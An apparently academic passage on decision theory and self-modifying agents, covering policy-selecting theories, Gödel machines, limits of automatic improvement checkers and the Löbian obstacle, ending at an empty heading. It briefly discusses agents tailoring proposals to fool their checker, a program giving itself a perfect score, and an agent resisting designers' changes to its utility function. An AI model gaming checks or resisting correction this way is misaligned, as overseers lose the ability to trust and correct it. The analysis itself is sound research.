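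Spohn adds the decision to the causal diagram as an event separate from the act. A decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink therefore brings $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, while deciding not to drink brings neither, so CDT favors deciding to drink. Spohn also holds that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink.

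He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the state of mind that leads to your choice also causes the prediction, CDT favors being in the state that leads to one-boxing, and this doesn't require causation backward in time.

Spohn's account requires the decision to come before the prediction, but in the usual story people hear about the boxes only afterward. He suggests that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that they discover this commitment when they deliberate. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. If an agent starts deciding only after the prediction, his diagram no longer applies and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. His theory therefore removes the motive for a rewrite only if the agent was already committed to one-boxing before the prediction.

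In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz sees a resemblance between Spohn's proposal and the cohesive and functional theories. He suggests that they all generalize the idea of binding oneself in advance to problems one doesn't yet know about.

### Why a fixed standard leads to stability

A simple argument explains why an agent would keep a policy-selecting theory. Suppose the agent ranks policies by

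V(π) = Σ P(o if π) × U(o),

and that the prior P, the utilities U and the interpretation of "if" never change.

1. A policy covers every situation the agent might meet, including offers to rewrite its code. Accepting a particular rewrite, and then acting as the new code dictates, is therefore part of some policy.
2. The agent follows a policy π* that has the highest value of V.
3. When an offer arrives, the agent still evaluates it by V. Accepting would mean following some other policy π′, which was already in the original comparison, so V(π′) is no higher than V(π*).
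4. The agent therefore never regards a rewrite as an improvement.

For example, suppose the hitchhiker reaches the city and finds it can rewrite itself to keep the money. A causal agent would see a gain of $1,000. A policy-selecting agent considers the policy of promising to pay and then rewriting itself. The driver would detect that lie too, so the policy has an expected loss of $990,000, and the agent decides not to rewrite itself.

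The argument allows ties. The agent might replace its program with a table listing the same actions, since V would be the same. This makes the theory reflectively consistent, but stable only in the looser sense that every approved successor follows a policy just as good by the original standard.

The argument also works for any prior and any fixed reading of "if". It applies to the causal version of cohesive decision theory, whose users pay the retro blackmailer and see no reason to change. Stability therefore can't show which of these theories is right. It also depends on three assumptions:

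- Payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on which algorithm it runs.
- The prior stays fixed.
- The agent knows all the relevant logical and mathematical facts from the outset.

### When the algorithm itself matters

The first assumption fails if someone rewards or punishes a particular algorithm. In an example from Arbital, an agent uses a logical decision theory, the family that includes the updateless and functional theories. A being would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if that theory led the agent to pick up a certain $20 bill, but the being doesn't care what causal agents do. If the agent could turn itself into a causal agent first, its successor could collect the $20 safely, so the original theory would recommend the rewrite.

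Computational demands have the same effect, even when nobody is malicious. Soares and Fallenstein mention a machine that might overheat if it calculates too much. Such a machine could have good reason to replace an exact procedure with a rough one.

Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge looks similar but works differently. A demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if it finds that you would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. The transparent box contains $1,000, as usual. Everyone takes both boxes in this new problem. If the demon makes no mistakes, those who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and those who would two-box get $1,001,000. Schwarz concludes that we can't tell which disposition pays better without knowing more about the world.

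That conclusion seems right, but the example doesn't threaten stability. The payoff still depends only on what the agent would do, and a policy can cover both problems. With perfect predictors, one-boxing in the original problem gains $999,000 there and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. A policy-selecting agent would therefore one-box only if it thought the original problem was at least about 1.001 times as likely as Newcomb's Revenge. The example does refute the claim that one-boxing is best whatever other problems the agent might face.

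One reader replied to Schwarz that everyday life often rewards people for being trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, fairness and each other, so many everyday cases may not resemble Newcomb's problem once we consider all of people's preferences.

### When the prior changes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects to judging choices by a prior. Suppose you first thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. He argues that if you judge by your prior, you should still choose avocado, which is absurd.

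A defender replying below the essay points out that a policy can be "choose whichever you turn out to like". Under the prior, this policy ranks above always choosing avocado, so ordinary learning is not a problem as long as the prior allowed for the evidence.

A harder case is an agent that comes to think its prior was a mistake. Suppose the hitchhiker decides in the city, without any new evidence, that it should have started out giving the driver only a 50% chance of judging correctly. Paying then has an expected loss of $500,500, compared with $500,000 for keeping the money. The agent would now approve a rewrite it would have rejected before.

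The choice of prior is also open to dispute. Meacham considers three interpretations of "initial credences". They might be the first credences the agent ever had, but it seems arbitrary to give these special authority. He finds it more attractive to use the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence. A third possibility is to use those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The choice affects what the agent does. If its initial credences already specify what is in both of Newcomb's boxes, the agent takes both boxes even under the evidential version of the theory.

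Meacham also gives a second formula that uses only the agent's current attitudes. It replaces the initial utilities with current ones, and averages over what the agent now thinks its initial credences might have been. This makes the rule easier to apply to an agent that doesn't remember its initial attitudes. But if the agent's goals change, or it revises its opinion about its initial credences, the ranking of policies can change, and the argument for stability no longer holds.

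### When logical facts are still unknown

Real agents can't work out every consequence of what they know. An agent might have another program's complete source code and still not know what the program will do. When the agent finds out, it learns something, even though the answer already followed logically from the code. A policy-selecting theory has to specify whether the agent should choose its policy before or after such discoveries.

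The timing can matter a great deal. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, which it does.

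The agent loses out because it calculates the human's choice and then treats it as fixed. It might have done better by choosing a number before calculating, if the human could foresee this. So it may wish it had been a different kind of agent, much as a causal agent does after a prediction. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory theory of reasoning under this kind of uncertainty.

The defender who answered MacAskill accepts this limit. He says updateless decision theory is clearly optimal by its own prior in single-player games that can be written as a tree of possible moves and events, but that this doesn't settle games with several players or cases of logical uncertainty. The stability argument is also well supported in those single-player games, because the tree determines what each policy would lead to.

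### What if the algorithm gave a different output?

Outside such games, the updateless and functional theories need an account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a logical or mathematical fact were different. An algorithm that outputs "one box" on a certain input does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with CDT.

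Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why the gap is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if functional decision theory recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed. If the theory's output for one problem were different, its outputs for other problems might be too, and the agent could choose an act because of its advantages in those other problems.

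One attempt at a precise account replaces "what would happen" with "what can be proved". Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, starting with the best, it searches for a proof that the outcome results if the agent's algorithm outputs a certain policy. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is losing nothing. There is a proof that refusing leads to this outcome but none that paying does, because the researcher would blackmail an agent that pays. The procedure therefore returns refusal.

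The method can go wrong when it evaluates another program. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and the payoffs for High, Medium and Low are 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program doesn't output "Medium". Since a false premise implies everything, one can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets 3. The method may therefore return Medium as the best policy.

This error can't occur when the procedure evaluates itself. If the procedure could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and would then choose it. That would contradict the first proof, so if arithmetic is consistent, the procedure can't prove that it would not choose a given policy. But the procedure needs an idealized device that can tell whether a proof exists, and the procedure fails when outcomes depend on chance or when the relevant facts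 can't be proved.

Another approach is to draw a diagram like those used for CDT, with a single node for the agent's algorithm and arrows from it to everything that depends on it. Whoever draws the diagram has to find every copy of the algorithm, even one written in a different programming language, and decide how to represent an opponent who copies the agent only 80% of the time.

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about what counts as a copy. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. The two machines run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same algorithm if it means "positive", and nothing about the machines themselves determines which meaning is correct.

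He also points out that a predictor may not need a model of the agent. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both, a predictor could do better than chance from nationality alone. Under functional decision theory, this would presumably count as a mere correlation, and the theory would recommend taking both boxes. It would then not recommend one-boxing in many versions of the problem meant to motivate it.

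Defenders have several answers. Yudkowsky and Soares note that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may turn out to be true. They add that an agent only needs to answer limited questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different decision. Arbital argues that if you have to imagine 91 is prime, you should at least imagine it is prime everywhere. Likewise, an agent that imagines its algorithm giving a different output should imagine that output wherever the algorithm runs.

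Arbital also questions whether causal counterfactuals are any more realistic. Suppose two-thirds of people take one box, and a causal agent uses this as its probability that the opaque box is full. It takes both boxes expecting about $667,667, but finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000. A causal theorist can reply that the agent had poor evidence, and would still have taken both boxes if it had known the opaque one was empty.

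Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by supposing that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reply that the predictor examines the function the agent actually uses. The agent would still have to imagine the predictor getting a different result from that function, which is again an impossible supposition.

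### Advice that looks costly

Even a precise version of these theories would still face the objection that its recommendations are implausible. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that functional decision theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that those it seems to give are extremely implausible.

In MacAskill's main example, you choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She made only one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so no one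 will ever predict your behavior again.

Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement for any decision theory: an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best option.

The recommendation comes from evaluating each policy before the prediction is made. Taking the right box always costs $100, while taking the left box loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Taking the left box is the better policy as long as burning to death is less bad than losing $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶.

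The defender replying to MacAskill accepts the recommendation. He argues that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that a theory should be judged by how its users do across all the resulting possibilities. MacAskill would reply that you are not in the other possibilities, and you can see the bomb. The two sides agree about every probability and payoff in the example, but disagree about whether an act should be judged by the beliefs you had before you saw the bomb or by the beliefs you have now.

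Schwarz gives a less exotic case, in which you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed. But he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

In another of Schwarz's examples, having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. Since you would rather exist miserably than not at all, the theory recommends having them. An agent in the same position who follows causal decision theory doesn't have children and has a better life. A reader objected that the story is contradictory if every generation is certain to choose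 alike. Schwarz replied that he meant only a probable connection, and that he saw no meaningful sense in which followers of functional decision theory do better in that version.

Cohesive decision theory also has awkward results. Meacham notes that it implies that the alcoholic from his earlier example should go to the bar, because it evaluates strategies as if the agent were sure to follow them.

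Both critics think an agent can get most of the benefits in other ways. MacAskill would use CDT to judge character traits separately from acts, as some causal theorists already do in Newcomb's problem. This means dropping the requirement that a rational agent should want to keep choosing rationally. Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others and is too proud to give in to threats. Such an agent would resist many blackmailers without changing its decision rule, but it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

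### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) approach the problem formally in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They study idealized learning agents whose beliefs cover whole universes, including the agents themselves. Each agent predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe.

Because the agent is uncertain what it will do, it can use ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what each possible action would indicate about other agents, without having to imagine that a mathematical truth is false. If two copies of such an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

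The agents expect some similarity from the start, without being told which others resemble them. The prior gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe in which two agents run similar programs has a shorter description than one in which they are unrelated.

The main results require the agent's prior to give some probability to the true universe. This is hard to arrange when agents predict each other, because each one's model has to include the other's model of it, and so on without end. To handle this, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles. These are hypothetical devices that can answer questions even about programs that consult them, and they avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random. The researchers show that agents with suitable priors can then predict one another consistently. They also prove that such agents come close to an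 equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself.

This is a substantial advance on the problem of mutual prediction, but such an equilibrium is weaker than reflective stability. The agents reason as EDT recommends and keep updating on what they observe. If such an agent received the message about a possible scandal, it would presumably pay the researcher, even though it would earlier have preferred a successor that refuses.

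## Rewriting on the strength of a proof

An agent that would prefer a different successor still needs a rule for when to rewrite itself. A very cautious rule is to make a change only after proving it is an improvement. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a theoretical machine that follows this rule and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it.

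### How the Gödel machine works

The machine's initial program has two parts. One deals with the environment by any method the designer chooses, even a poor one, and the other searches for proofs. The machine lives for T time steps and can receive a reward at each. Its utility at any time is the total reward it can expect from then on:

u(s, Env) = E[Σ r(τ) | s, Env],

where r(τ) is the reward at step τ and the sum runs from the present step to T. The symbol s stands for everything in the machine's memory, including its program, and Env stands for the state of the environment. E is the expected value, given what the machine knows about how the environment might respond.

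The designer also gives the machine axioms to reason from. They cover:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the memory
- what the initial program is
- how the environment might respond to the machine's outputs
- which events bring rewards, and what actions and computations cost
- the formula for utility
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability

It isn't circular to put a description of the program inside the program, because a program can print its own code.

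The machine then works as follows:

1. It runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory currently contains.
2. A proof-writing program also writes a candidate for the machine's new code.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem". This is a statement that running the candidate at a particular time t₁ has higher utility than carrying on with the old code.
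4. If it is, and there is still time before t₁, the machine hands control to the candidate. The candidate may rewrite any of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

A single bit of memory, the "switchbit", records whether the machine switches. The target theorem is therefore

u(s with switchbit = 1, Env) > u(s with switchbit = 0, Env),

with both sides evaluated at t₁.

The search gives more time to proof-writing programs with a higher initial probability, which usually means shorter ones. If a program with probability P would find a proof in f steps, the whole search takes on the order of f/P steps. For a 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is about 10³⁰ times as long as running the program alone. Schmidhuber expects the machine to speed up its own search, and points out that it needn't calculate exact utilities to do so. It may be easy to prove that doubling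 the speed of a subroutine is worth the time the change takes, but the machine has to find the first such proof with the slow search.

### What "optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in the sense that running the new code has higher utility than waiting for the search to produce an alternative. This holds because a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so the utility of not switching already includes the benefit of any better rewrite it would find later.

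For example, suppose a machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 per step. It has found a rewrite that would earn 2 per step but would never search again. Its axioms imply that ten more steps of searching will find a rewrite that earns 3 per step. Switching now is worth 200, and waiting is worth 10 + (90 × 3) = 280, so the target theorem is false and the machine waits. But if the new code would keep searching and also find the better rewrite in ten steps, switching now is worth 20 + 270 = 290, and the machine switches.

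In the second case, the value of the first rewrite depends partly on the rewrite that follows it. Schmidhuber concludes that a proof of a target theorem covers all the later changes that the present one leads to, so the machine needs no separate level of reasoning about improving the way it improves itself. Such a proof may have to deal with what the successor will prove, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this difficult.

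Despite the word "optimal", the theorem doesn't establish that the final program is the best possible or that the machine will ever find a rewrite. If the machine can't prove any target theorem, it will keep running its first program, however bad that program is. Consistency is also a weak requirement, because consistent axioms can be false. A machine whose axioms misdescribe the environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

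Demanding a proof is less restrictive than it sounds, because the proof concerns *expected* utility. The machine has to show only that a rewrite is worth making given the probabilities in the axioms, not that it will turn out well. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine-controlled agent at 8 p.m. with an empty fridge and shops that close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than going hungry. He also argues that if nobody can prove a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either.

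### Whether a proof can correct a faulty decision theory

The target theorem has a decision theory built into it. The machine has to compare switching with not switching, even though its code may already determine which it will do. Schmidhuber's notation represents the two options by changing one bit in the description of the memory and leaving the environment at that moment as it is. The machine therefore never has to assume something that contradicts its own code, which avoids the earlier problem that a false premise implies everything. But this is also how CDT treats choices, since it holds fixed whatever a predictor has already done.

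The effect is clearest in Newcomb's problem. Once the predictor has acted, a rewrite that makes the machine take only the closed box loses $1,000 whether that box is full or empty, so a machine with true axioms will never prove that the rewrite is useful. A machine whose first program takes only the closed box could prove that it should switch to taking both.

The result is different if the predictor has yet to read the machine's code and this is the machine's last chance to rewrite itself before it does. The axioms can describe the predictor, so the machine can prove that it should become a one-boxer, and it rewrites itself into Son of CDT.

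A designer could choose a different standard. If the comparison used probabilities conditional on switching, instead of holding the environment fixed, the machine would follow evidential decision theory and could prove that the one-boxing rewrite was useful even after the prediction. Schmidhuber allows any utility function that a designer can formalize, and mentions one based on the worst case instead of the average. In the earlier choice between medicines, a worst-case machine could correctly prove that Medicine 1 is better, while an expected-utility machine could correctly prove that Medicine 2 is.

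The machine can replace its utility function or its target theorem, but only if the new version is provably better by the old one. A proof can therefore correct a decision theory only where the change is an improvement by that theory's own standard. A causal machine can improve how it responds to future predictors. A risk-weighted machine that might face the earlier problems A and B could prove that it should commit to taking the coin. Neither machine can correct a fault if the faulty choice is right by its current standard.

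Mistaken beliefs are easier to correct, because the machine can record its observations as theorems and reason from them. But if something happens that an axiom rules out, the axioms contradict the record, and the machine can then prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber notes that axioms stated as probabilities avoid some of these contradictions, since an unlikely event doesn't contradict a prediction that it was unlikely.

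### Why no automatic check is perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no procedure that always halts can, for all programs, accept every real improvement and reject every other change. This limits what a designer can expect from a reliable check that is less strict than a proof. They have also formalized their proof so that a computer can check it. In the proof, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q has the higher score.

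Suppose there were a perfect checker that always halted and either accepted or rejected the change from p to q.

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0. Its score is 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the checker on the change from p to q itself. If the checker accepts the change, q outputs 0. If the checker rejects it, q outputs 1. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this.
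3. If the checker accepts, q scores 0, which is no better than p. The checker has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
4. If the checker rejects, q scores 1, which is better than p. The checker has rejected a real improvement.

The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. If a decision rule can be any program, its expected payoff is such a score, so no general procedure can identify exactly which changes of decision rule raise the expected payoff.

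Moser and colleagues also consider several ways around the result. One is to require only a procedure that searches a list of proposals and returns one improvement if there is any. This also fails, because the list can consist of copies of p and one other program, which runs the search procedure and outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if not. Letting the checker toss coins and make mistakes up to a third of the time doesn't help, because one could simulate every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. Keeping the checker secret makes it harder for an adversary to write q, but q still exists. The theorems don't cover a checker that consults a human, since that isn't a purely computational procedure.

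These are worst-case results, so they don't show that self-improvement is impossible or that a checker will fail on the proposals it actually receives. A program like q is also an odd candidate for a better decision theory, since it behaves well only if the checker rejects it. But a system that learns to predict its checker could produce proposals with a similar flaw, because it can tailor them to what the checker will accept.

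### What a demand for proof misses

A checker can require a proof that a change is an improvement before approving it. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, every approved change is an improvement. This is a more useful compromise than rejecting every change to avoid bad ones, or accepting every change to avoid missing good ones.

But such a checker misses infinitely many improvements. With the simple score above, a computer could in principle list every change that has a proof by working through all possible proofs, but it could not list every real improvement. To confirm that p scores 0, it may have to confirm that p will run forever, and no method can do this in every case where it is true. If the checker missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to its list would give a complete list, which no computer can produce.

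It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Schmidhuber had already accepted that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. He argued that general undecidability results matter little for a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. That is a fair point about infinite behavior, but a machine with limited time must also ignore any improvement whose proof is too long to find.

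### Testing within a time limit

Limiting the test removes the logical obstacle. Suppose the checker runs each program for at most T steps, counting it as a failure if it hasn't finished, and generates a fixed number of proposals with a time limit on each. It can then try them all, and Moser and colleagues show that it will return an improvement whenever there is one among them and never return anything else. The program q is no longer an obstacle because it has to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it fails.

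But the guarantee now applies only to the score within the time limit. A series of updates can raise that score at every step while the true score falls. In Moser and colleagues' example, there are 2k tasks, and a program succeeds at a task by eventually outputting 1. The first program solves every task, but too slowly for the test. Each update makes one task fast and gives up on another. With six tasks (k = 3), the results are:

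| Program | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Never solved | Score on the test | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, the score on the test rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. No program in the series refers to itself or is designed to fool the checker. An agent that compared decision rules only on problems with quick payoffs could make the same mistake and give up slow gains, such as a reputation for keeping promises, that never show up in the test. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

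*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence that meets a preset standard. The machine divides a fixed total allowance for error among all the tests it will ever run. For instance, it could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first test, 1.25% on the second and so on, for a total of 5%. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%. A smaller allowance lowers that chance but causes the machine to miss more real improvements. As with a proof, "improvement" still means a better result on the chosen measure.

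Working systems rely on tests because, in practice, it is rarely possible to prove that a change to a complex AI system will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own tools and workflow, but not its language model. They tested each new version on programming tasks and kept an archive of versions to build on. After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark. The agent could not change the procedure that managed the archive and picked versions to develop. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that an agent can also edit how it generates later modifications. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose evaluators improve along with its agents. Its coding agent passed 82.1% of the tasks held back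 from the search on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a system with fixed evaluators. All these systems revise code that helps them perform tasks, and none replaces one decision theory with another.

### When the power to rewrite is harmless

An agent could also choose rewrites as it chooses any other action, by estimating their expected utility. Everitt and colleagues model agents that can install any policy or utility function at any time, and find that whether choosing rewrites this way is safe depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

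| Type of agent | Utility function it applies to future events | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its current one | Installs a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | Is indifferent between good and bad rewrites |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it is about to install | Makes only harmless rewrites |

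The chess program that gave itself a perfect score is a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent might damage itself by accident, because it doesn't realize that a rewrite will change what it does. A realistic agent avoids both mistakes. If it takes an action a that also installs a policy π′, it values the action at

Q(a) = E[u + γV(π′)],

where u is the utility of the next step by its current standard, V(π′) is the value of what π′ will do after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight.

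Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will act just as well, judged by its original utility function. Suppose a new policy would act worse than the original after one possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so installing that policy would lower its expected utility, and an agent that always takes the best action won't install it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The new policies may still behave badly in situations the agent will never reach.

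The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do and never makes a mistake in choosing. It also assumes that the agent's utility and observations depend on its rewrites only through the actions they lead to. This second assumption excludes any predictor that reads the agent's code, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the case of a causal agent that rewrites itself before a prediction.

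"Harmless" also means harmless by the agent's original standard. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to change that function. If they had told it to explore its environment even when this lowered expected utility, it might rewrite itself to stop exploring.

### When small mistakes add up

Real agents do not always find the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents whose choices can fall short of the best expected utility by a small amount ε. The paper keeps most of the earlier assumptions, including unlimited power to self-modify and no predictors that read code. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so an agent's total discounted utility from any point onward is at most 1/(1 − γ).

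The expected loss at step t, valued from that step onward, can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The proof uses discounting, which makes a loss of δ at step t count as only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent first chooses. The agent's first choice can lose at most ε by its own estimate, so γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The loss also can't exceed the total the agent has to lose. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose loss comes within a factor of γ of this limit.

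For example, when γ = 0.9, the most an agent can get is 10. Suppose its margin of error ε is 0.01, and it can install a successor that acts perfectly for 66 steps and gets nothing afterwards. Measured from the start, the agent loses only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within its margin of error. But 66 steps later, the successor loses all of the 10 it could have had. The limit on the loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45 and the full 10 by step 67. An agent that kept a rule with an error of at most 0.01 in every situation would never lose more than 0.01.

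An agent that really cares less about the future has no reason to object, since its total loss is still at most ε from where it started. The result matters more if the designers care about the long run and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable. Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and that such agents may do better. They also assume that nobody can step in to correct the agent.

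Setting ε to zero recovers the theorem about perfectly rational agents. Tětek and colleagues add that this theorem holds only with probability 1, not in every possible case. The correction makes no difference if, as Everitt and colleagues assumed, the agent gives every observation a positive probability, because then no finite series of observations has probability zero.

Errors in what an agent knows do less harm than errors in how it chooses. Consider an agent that always picks the action it judges best, again with γ = 0.9. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of a possible 10. If instead the probabilities it gives to what it will observe next are off by at most 0.01, it can lose up to about 1.65. Neither limit grows over time, because the agent rejects any successor that looks worse by its slightly mistaken standard,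 so each successor inherits the mistake without making it larger.

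## Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

Everitt and colleagues assumed that an agent knows what each rewrite will do. It might for a small patch, but no agent can foresee every choice of a successor that makes better decisions than it does, because it would then already decide equally well. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in work summarized in *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent must therefore judge a smarter successor by general facts about how the successor reasons, which they call Vingean reflection. They study agents that do this with formal proofs. They doubt that real agents would base all their behavior on proofs, but think proof is the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

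*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes creating a successor as a special kind of principal-agent problem. The original agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor is much more intelligent. The successor could do harm by reasoning badly, even if it isn't malicious.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that would approve building agents very similar to themselves. They called these "tiling" agents because the design repeats like tiles. A theorem of logic is an obstacle to the most obvious way of building one.

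### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Numbers can encode proofs, so T can express statements about what T itself proves. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Someone who relies on T presumably believes □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true", for every statement φ. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only when it is no help:

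If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can vouch for a possible proof of φ only if it can already prove φ.

The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then φ." Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proved L, it would also prove that it proves L, because T can check its own proofs. From these two results, it could derive φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
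3. Combining this with □φ → φ, T proves "if T proves L, then φ". But this is L itself, so T has proved L.
4. By step 1, T proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that T is consistent. So a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The argument needs self-reference and a few simple principles about proof, which many theories of knowledge and belief share. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L. In one of them, KD45, an agent never believes a contradiction. If □ means "the agent believes", this is □φ → φ for a contradictory φ, so Löb's theorem lets the logic prove the contradiction. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem, and notes that most models of agency in game theory, computer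 science and philosophy rely on one of the vulnerable logics.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning it meets whatever standard the agent cares about. The agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. Building the successor is also an action, so T must first prove that building it is safe. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, so it needs a general proof that every action the successor takes is safe.

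By examining the successor's code, T can prove that if the successor takes b, then T proves that b is safe. To finish the argument, it needs

□(b is safe) → (b is safe)

for every b. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular action only if it can prove that the action is safe. To approve the successor in this way, T would therefore have to prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. An agent with a sound T will never approve its successor by this argument, and an agent whose T does prove all these statements will approve anything.

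The result is odd because the agent acts on T's proofs itself but cannot approve an exact copy of itself that will act on T's proofs later. If the successor has already proved that b is safe, the agent can check the proof and accept it, but it cannot approve proofs that no one has found yet.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly distinguishes accepting one judgment from affirming every judgment that another agent might make. It suggests allowing the second agent to think but not to act. For example, this could mean letting a self-modifying machine improve the code that searches for proofs but not rewrite the code that approves actions. The drawback is that the code that approves actions would never improve.

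Another option is to compare the two agents' proof checkers. The theorem prover Milawa will replace its checker with a new one, which can be faster, if it gets a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. The proof doesn't have to show that either checker is right, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. An agent could approve successors on the same basis, but it would be making an exception to its own rule, because it would know that it could have approved the successor's actions itself without having proved that they are safe.

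### Successors with weaker systems

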